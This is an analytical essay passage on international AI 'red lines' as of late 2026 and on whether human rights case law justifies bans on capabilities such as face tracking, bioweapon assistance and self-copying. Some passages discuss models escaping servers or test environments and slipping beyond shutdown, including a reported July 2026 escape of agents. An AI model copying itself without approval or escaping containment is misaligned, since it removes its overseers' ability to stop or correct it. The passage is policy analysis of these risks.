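The American and Russian objections are mainly about who sets the red lines. The US government has reportedly asked companies to pause research on breaking encryption, so it accepts some limits on capabilities if it controls them. National rules may be enough for a harm that stays in one country, such as social scoring, but they work poorly against self-copying. A model that escapes from a server in one country can run in any other.

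Washington and Beijing have also agreed on a few narrow points. In 2024 their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, which is one of the Global Call's proposed lines. The Center on International Cooperation also reports a deal between them on AI incidents. The nuclear agreement was a much smaller concession than a limit on AI self-improvement would be, because both governments have an obvious interest in avoiding an accidental nuclear war and neither gives up a commercial product by keeping AI away from the launch decision.

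### Where the talks stand in December 2026

The Global Call's organisers had hoped that the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July, would define red lines. States could then have opened treaty negotiations by the end of the year. In late November, however, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging countries to agree on common baselines for frontier AI. With less than four weeks left, governments have no general agreement on red lines, and the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline.

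Governments have moved towards testing and oversight rather than bans. In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want mandatory testing before release, and they asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states is a much weaker response than a ban, though it could lead to one. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

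France, Britain and Japan signed the Paris Call of 9 November. The official text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), lists nine states and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, but set no shared limit on risk. Companies must comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the level of protection can differ between countries.

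The Paris Call's promise on shutdowns is the closest it comes to a red line. Developers must be able to stop a model during training, during internal use and after release, but only for operations "within their control". A copy that had escaped to another company's server would fall outside the promise, so shutdown mechanisms offer little protection once a model has copied itself. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and CeSIA, one of the two groups behind the Global Call, criticized the declaration as too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

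On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres called on states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that they could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Such a framework could include red lines, but Guterres did not make them a condition. He was firmer about weapons: Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons, and again urged states to negotiate a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

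His timetable runs to November 2027. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also wants to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency. Both efforts will need US support because several leading developers are based there, but the US president has rejected international control.

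## Whether the human rights reasoning carries over to AI capabilities

Global Partners Digital argues that states need no new obligations to adopt red lines, because human rights law already requires them. If so, the reasoning behind the proposed ban on Pegasus should also support bans on some AI capabilities. That reasoning applies almost unchanged to AI that a state uses to watch people. Bans on capabilities that could cause a catastrophe need a different legal basis, the state's duty to protect life. The courts that developed this duty have mostly let governments choose how to fulfil it.

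### The argument in premises

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A measure that no available safeguard can keep necessary and proportionate is unlawful.
2. Some AI capabilities are like that.
3. So states should forbid those capabilities.

The first premise follows from the human rights test, but it concerns measures, meaning things a state does to people, such as searching a phone. A capability is not a measure. A police force that owns tracking software but never uses it has arguably not interfered with anyone's privacy. The argument therefore has to explain when building or having a capability is itself wrong.

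The second premise is a strong factual claim. People can easily confuse "the present safeguards don't work" with "no available safeguard would work". Anthropic's judgment about releasing models like Claude Mythos Preview changed within nine weeks. The premise also has to specify how people get the model, because the company's safeguards don't cover a downloaded copy.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because a state could ban the unlawful uses without banning the capability. Justifying a ban on the capability requires showing that a ban on uses would fail, that a ban on the capability would work better, and that its drawbacks would be proportionate to the danger. The European Data Protection Supervisor's case against Pegasus had a similar gap between objecting to its use and objecting to its possession. The gap is wider for AI because a dangerous capability often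 comes with many useful ones.

A better version of the argument starts from the state's duty to protect people from dangers that no available safeguard can bring within the limits of human rights law. A particular AI capability creates such a danger once someone builds or releases a system that has it. Only a ban on the capability would reduce the danger enough, so the state must ban it.

### The duty to protect life

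The leading case on dangerous activities is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), about a rubbish tip in Istanbul. Rotting waste produces methane, and in May 1991 an expert report warned that the tip had no means of preventing an explosion. The city council did not fix the problem and opposed an attempt to close the site temporarily. In April 1993 the methane exploded, and nine of the applicant's relatives died.

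The European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life obliges states to guard against any activity, public or private, that may endanger lives. States' rules must cover the activity's licensing, operation, security and supervision, and must suit the level of risk. A court could apply most of this unchanged to an AI developer.

But the court counted running waste sites among activities that are dangerous by nature and still did not require Turkey to ban them. It thought installing a gas-extraction system in time could have been effective without costing too much, so the danger was mitigable. Turkey violated the right to life because its authorities did too little about a real and immediate risk that they knew or should have known about. An AI capability can likewise be dangerous by nature but still mitigable, and therefore not inherently unsafe.

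The European Court of Human Rights' *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) extended similar duties to a slower, global harm. An association of older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about climate change, which exposes them to dangerous heatwaves. The court found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. It left open whether the right to life applied, but said the principles under the two rights are largely the same.

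Under one of these principles, a state's duty depends on where a threat comes from and "the extent to which one or the other risk is susceptible to mitigation". A risk that is hard to mitigate can therefore reduce the duty, since the law does not demand the impossible. That makes sense for an earthquake, but an AI capability is closer to the rubbish tip because people can avoid the danger by not creating it. The lack of safeguards should therefore count in favour of stopping the activity.

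### How much the rulings leave to the state

In the climate case, the court gave states little discretion over whether to fight climate change and what targets to set, but wide discretion over how to meet them. Switzerland lost because it had missed earlier targets, had not quantified how much it could still emit, and had no emission targets in law for 2025 to 2030. The court did not say which activities the country should ban.

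In 2021, the applicants in an Austrian case asked a minister to ban the sale of fossil fuels from set dates, such as 2025 for solid fuels and 2040 for aviation fuel. In *Peter Fliegenschnee and Others against Austria* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected their case, holding that the right to private life does not entitle anyone to a particular measure of their choice. The minister also had no power under Austrian law to order the ban. In Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026), Darian Pavli, a judge of the court, explains that the court looks mainly at a country's overall progress and lets the government choose the combination of measures.

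The Austrian decision is a discouraging precedent for asking a court to ban an AI capability. But letting states choose how to cut emissions makes sense because many combinations of cuts produce the same total. If only one measure could prevent a catastrophe, the state would have no real choice. A claimant who could prove that no safeguard works could therefore argue that the Austrian reasoning doesn't apply, though no court has yet accepted this argument.

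States would probably have wider discretion over their aims for AI than for climate change. The court relied on strong scientific evidence about climate change and on targets that states had already accepted under the Paris Agreement. States have no comparable agreement on how much risk of an AI catastrophe is acceptable.

A claimant would also struggle to get a hearing. The court rejected the complaints of four individual Swiss women because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough, but it let the association sue under special rules for climate cases. Someone who fears a future AI disaster would find it even harder to show a personal effect. The court also has no jurisdiction over the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based.

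### The case for precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must act against the risk of human extinction from AI. They combine the right to life with the *precautionary principle*, which says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious and irreversible harm. They point out that General Comment 36 endorses precaution for environmental threats to life.

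They also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. The case supports them only partly, because the Committee found no violation of the right to life, reasoning that Australia still had time to protect the islanders who had complained. The same reasoning would let a government postpone action on an AI danger it expected in ten years, but it would be a weak justification for delay if the danger could arrive much sooner.

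Druzin and colleagues argue that no legitimate aim could make human extinction proportionate. That is plainly true, but governments have to decide how large a risk of extinction they may allow in return for medicines, better software and other benefits AI might provide. They can't derive that limit from the fact that extinction itself would be disproportionate.

The strongest form of the precautionary principle would make developers prove a product is safe before they sell it. Druzin and colleagues favour this for AI but concede that it does not yet have enough international support. In a 2010 dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to use the principle to shift the burden of proof. A weaker form allows governments to restrict a product before the danger is certain but does not require them to.

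The weaker form has much better legal support. The EU's Court of Justice lets authorities take protective measures before the seriousness of a health risk is fully apparent, and trade tribunals have let governments rely on the views of a respected minority of scientists. A government that chose to ban an AI capability could use these rulings to defend itself against a company or a trading partner, but the law is currently less useful for forcing a reluctant government to adopt a ban.

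The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI also leaves the decision to governments. Article 16(4) requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but this duty does not extend to capabilities.

### A general-purpose model has many uses

The most obvious difference between spyware and a general-purpose model is that spyware exists to break into devices, while the model may be used for anything from writing software to explaining a diagnosis. A ban on spyware takes away one of investigators' methods, but a ban on a model could mean that millions of people lose a tool they use for harmless work.

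Amnesty International objects to Pegasus spyware partly because it does many things and nobody can restrict it to what one lawful purpose needs. A general-purpose AI model is hard to restrict for a similar reason. Its breadth makes its dangers harder to contain, but also increases the benefits that a ban would remove.

The objection is therefore strong against banning whole models or banning abilities, such as finding software flaws, that developers can't separate from useful ones. It is much weaker when a developer can remove the dangerous knowledge with little damage to the rest of the model.

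### The harm may never happen

When police search a phone with Pegasus, the owner certainly loses privacy, but an AI catastrophe may never happen, and nobody can measure how likely it is. In a 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite, over a third of the researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That shows the concern is common among experts, but their opinions don't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

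The law professor John McGinnis argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because the benefits of AI are certain and the danger is speculative. But courts already give legal weight to harm that has not happened. In *Podchasov*, the European Court of Human Rights counted the risk that criminals would exploit a backdoor. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts precaution for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, but he wants regulators to choose the least costly measures that work.

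Uncertainty about the probability of harm still matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. If an AI system creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills ten million people, it causes an average of 1,000 deaths a year, which would justify expensive precautions. If the chance is 1 in ten million, the average is one death a year. These averages may understate how much worse it is to lose ten million people at once, but a regulator who doesn't know which probability is closer to the truth still can't judge whether a costly ban is proportionate.

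The law also sets a minimum standard of evidence. In the Austrian case, the court said the right to life applies to climate change only if there is a "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life". A demonstration that a model gives untrained people substantial help with a weapon might meet that standard, but a general fear of superintelligence probably would not.

### Human rights law binds states first

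Private companies build most advanced AI, and human rights treaties do not bind them directly. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* explains that all companies have a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. This responsibility is not a legal obligation.

The duty to protect life largely answers this objection, since it requires states to regulate dangerous private activities. But when a state has failed to regulate a company, a court will usually find only that the rules are inadequate, and the government can fix them with licences, audits or a ban. If the state itself were using an unlawful tool, the court could order it to stop.

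This limits Global Partners Digital's claim that red lines merely apply existing law. The claim is convincing for social scoring and mass surveillance by governments, where the state itself interferes with people's rights. For dangerous capabilities controlled by private actors, existing law requires states to protect people but does not clearly require a red line.

### A weighing can change with the safeguards

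If a capability is unlawful only because its harm outweighs its benefits, better safeguards or larger benefits could make it lawful. One could try to avoid this by arguing that a catastrophe destroys the essence of the right to life, and that no benefit can justify doing so. Koen Lenaerts's two criteria, the intensity and the extent of a limitation, seem to fit, because a catastrophe would deprive its victims of that right entirely and could reach everyone.

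But the idea of a fixed core, which Scarcello discusses as the absolute theory, works best for a measure that deliberately takes something away, such as reading all of a person's messages. Releasing an AI model creates only a risk of death, as building a road does. If every such risk violated the essence of the right to life, states would have to ban cars.

Risks therefore have to be weighed to some extent, and the verdict must stay open to revision. This is a reason to review bans rather than reject them, because a government can lift a ban when somebody develops a safeguard that works, but it cannot undo an epidemic. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, such as when a patient dies before a drug arrives, so the advantage of waiting is largest for capabilities with few benefits.

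### Bans restrain only those who comply

The last objection is that responsible developers would obey a ban while criminals, rival companies and hostile states ignored it. This matters legally as well as practically because, according to Stoyanova (2024), duties to protect rest on the idea that people would have been better off if the state had acted. If a ban would only move a capability to a more careless developer, human rights law gives a weak reason to impose it.

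In the climate case, the court ruled that each state must do its part. This works for emissions because every tonne a country avoids helps a little. A dangerous AI model is different because a single published copy may supply everyone who wants one. A partial ban can still delay such a model if only a few developers can build it, and others can use that time to repair software or stockpile vaccines.

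This objection has almost no force for surveillance, because a city that stops its police from tracking people protects its residents even if every other city allows it.

### Three capabilities compared

The table applies four questions from the cases on spyware, interception and encryption to three AI capabilities.

| Question | City-wide face tracking | Substantial help in making biological weapons | Self-copying without human approval |
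|---|---|---|---|
| How deep is the harm? | Deep and certain | Possibly mass death; likelihood unknown | Depends on what the copies do; little evidence |
| Can the capability be limited? | Only by building a different system | Partly on company servers; doubtful after weights are public | Yes in principle before a copy escapes; hardly at all afterwards |
| Can its use be audited? | Yes, if the operator must keep logs | On company servers, but not in downloaded copies | On the developer's servers, but not elsewhere |
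| Does it reach bystanders? | Yes, everyone who passes a camera | Yes, anyone the disease reaches | Owners of the computers it uses; beyond that, unknown |

### City-wide face tracking

If a police force connects every camera in a city to software that identifies each passer-by and stores where they went, the system will record who visits a clinic, a mosque or a journalist. This harm is certain because the system causes it even when it makes no mistakes.

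It is less certain that the system destroys the essence of privacy. The EU's Court of Justice allows a state facing a serious threat to national security to have everyone's phone location data stored for a limited time, and a government could argue that face tracking produces the same information. A good reply is that people can avoid phone tracking by leaving their phones at home, but they have no equivalent way to avoid face tracking.

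Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, make a similar point in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018), which calls for a complete ban on the technology. They add that governments already have cameras and databases of names and photographs, such as driving licence records, so going from occasional searches to constant tracking takes little more than software. They expect that rules permitting some uses would make the technology normal and help it spread.

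Critics think a complete ban goes too far. When San Francisco banned its agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the approach extreme. He said the technology could help find missing elderly people and fight sex trafficking.

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020, then in 2022 allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes. In 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the police had spent about two years receiving automatic alerts from a private network of live cameras, which the rules did not allow. This supports Hartzog and Selinger's fear about limited permissions, but it is only one city's experience, and it also shows how quickly a council can repeal a ban.

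The human rights argument clearly supports forbidding the tracking system. A log would let an auditor check who searched the records, but the police would still have recorded everyone. A different system that looks for one missing person and immediately deletes all other faces might be lawful. The case for banning that system as well depends on how often police exceed their limits and how much crime the technology solves, and there is little good evidence on either.

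### Substantial help in making biological weapons

The Beijing scientists would forbid AI systems that make people substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction. Biological weapons have no legitimate use to weigh against the harm. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans them, forbids its parties to help anyone make them, and requires each party to prevent such work on its territory. States have already agreed on the aim, as they had for the climate, so a court could reasonably give them little discretion over whether to act.

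The depth of the harm and its reach to bystanders are also clear, because a contagious disease could kill people who had nothing to do with the attack. The likelihood is uncertain, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as advice, and nobody can ethically test whether a model's help would lead to a working weapon. Researchers can compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet, but they have to use harmless substitute tasks, and success at those may not translate to success at making a weapon.

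As with hacking, filters, customer checks and logs work only while the company runs the model itself. Leaving the knowledge out of the model may protect downloaded copies too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for several fairly small models. The models were highly resistant to later training on the subject and did no worse on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. A much larger model might also work out some of what the filter removed.

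The evidence doesn't support banning every model with extensive knowledge of biology. The argument is much stronger against publishing the weights of a model that has been shown to give substantial help, because no current safeguard reliably survives publication. A ban on publishing those weights is the best candidate for a limit based on a capability, though it would cover only one way of releasing the model. The main thing still missing is a test for when help becomes substantial.

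### Self-copying without human approval

Copying a file harms nobody by itself. If a model copies itself to an outside server without approval, the server's owner suffers an intrusion, but any larger harm depends on what the copy does next. It might do nothing, or it might attack other computers while its developer cannot switch it off. Human rights law is difficult to apply before the copy does something, because it is hard to name a person whose rights are at risk.

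A developer can limit copying on its own servers by securing the model's weights and requiring approval, and an auditor can inspect both safeguards, but neither can control a copy that has already escaped. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows that containment can fail, though breaking out of a test environment is only one of the steps a model must take to copy itself.

Zeng and colleagues see red lines as external fail-safes that should hold even if a developer fails to give a system good values. This justifies a limit here better than the right to life does. The approval step protects people even if nobody can predict what an escaped copy would do, just as a reactor's containment building protects them if the operators are wrong about the core.

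Forbidding *unapproved* copying also places little burden on developers, who can keep moving models between servers as long as somebody authorises it. On Sunstein's approach, a precaution that imposes little burden needs much less evidence of danger than a burdensome one. The same argument doesn't justify banning every model that might be able to copy itself, which would be much more burdensome. A government would need evidence that approval and security cannot contain such models to justify that ban, and that evidence does not yet exist.
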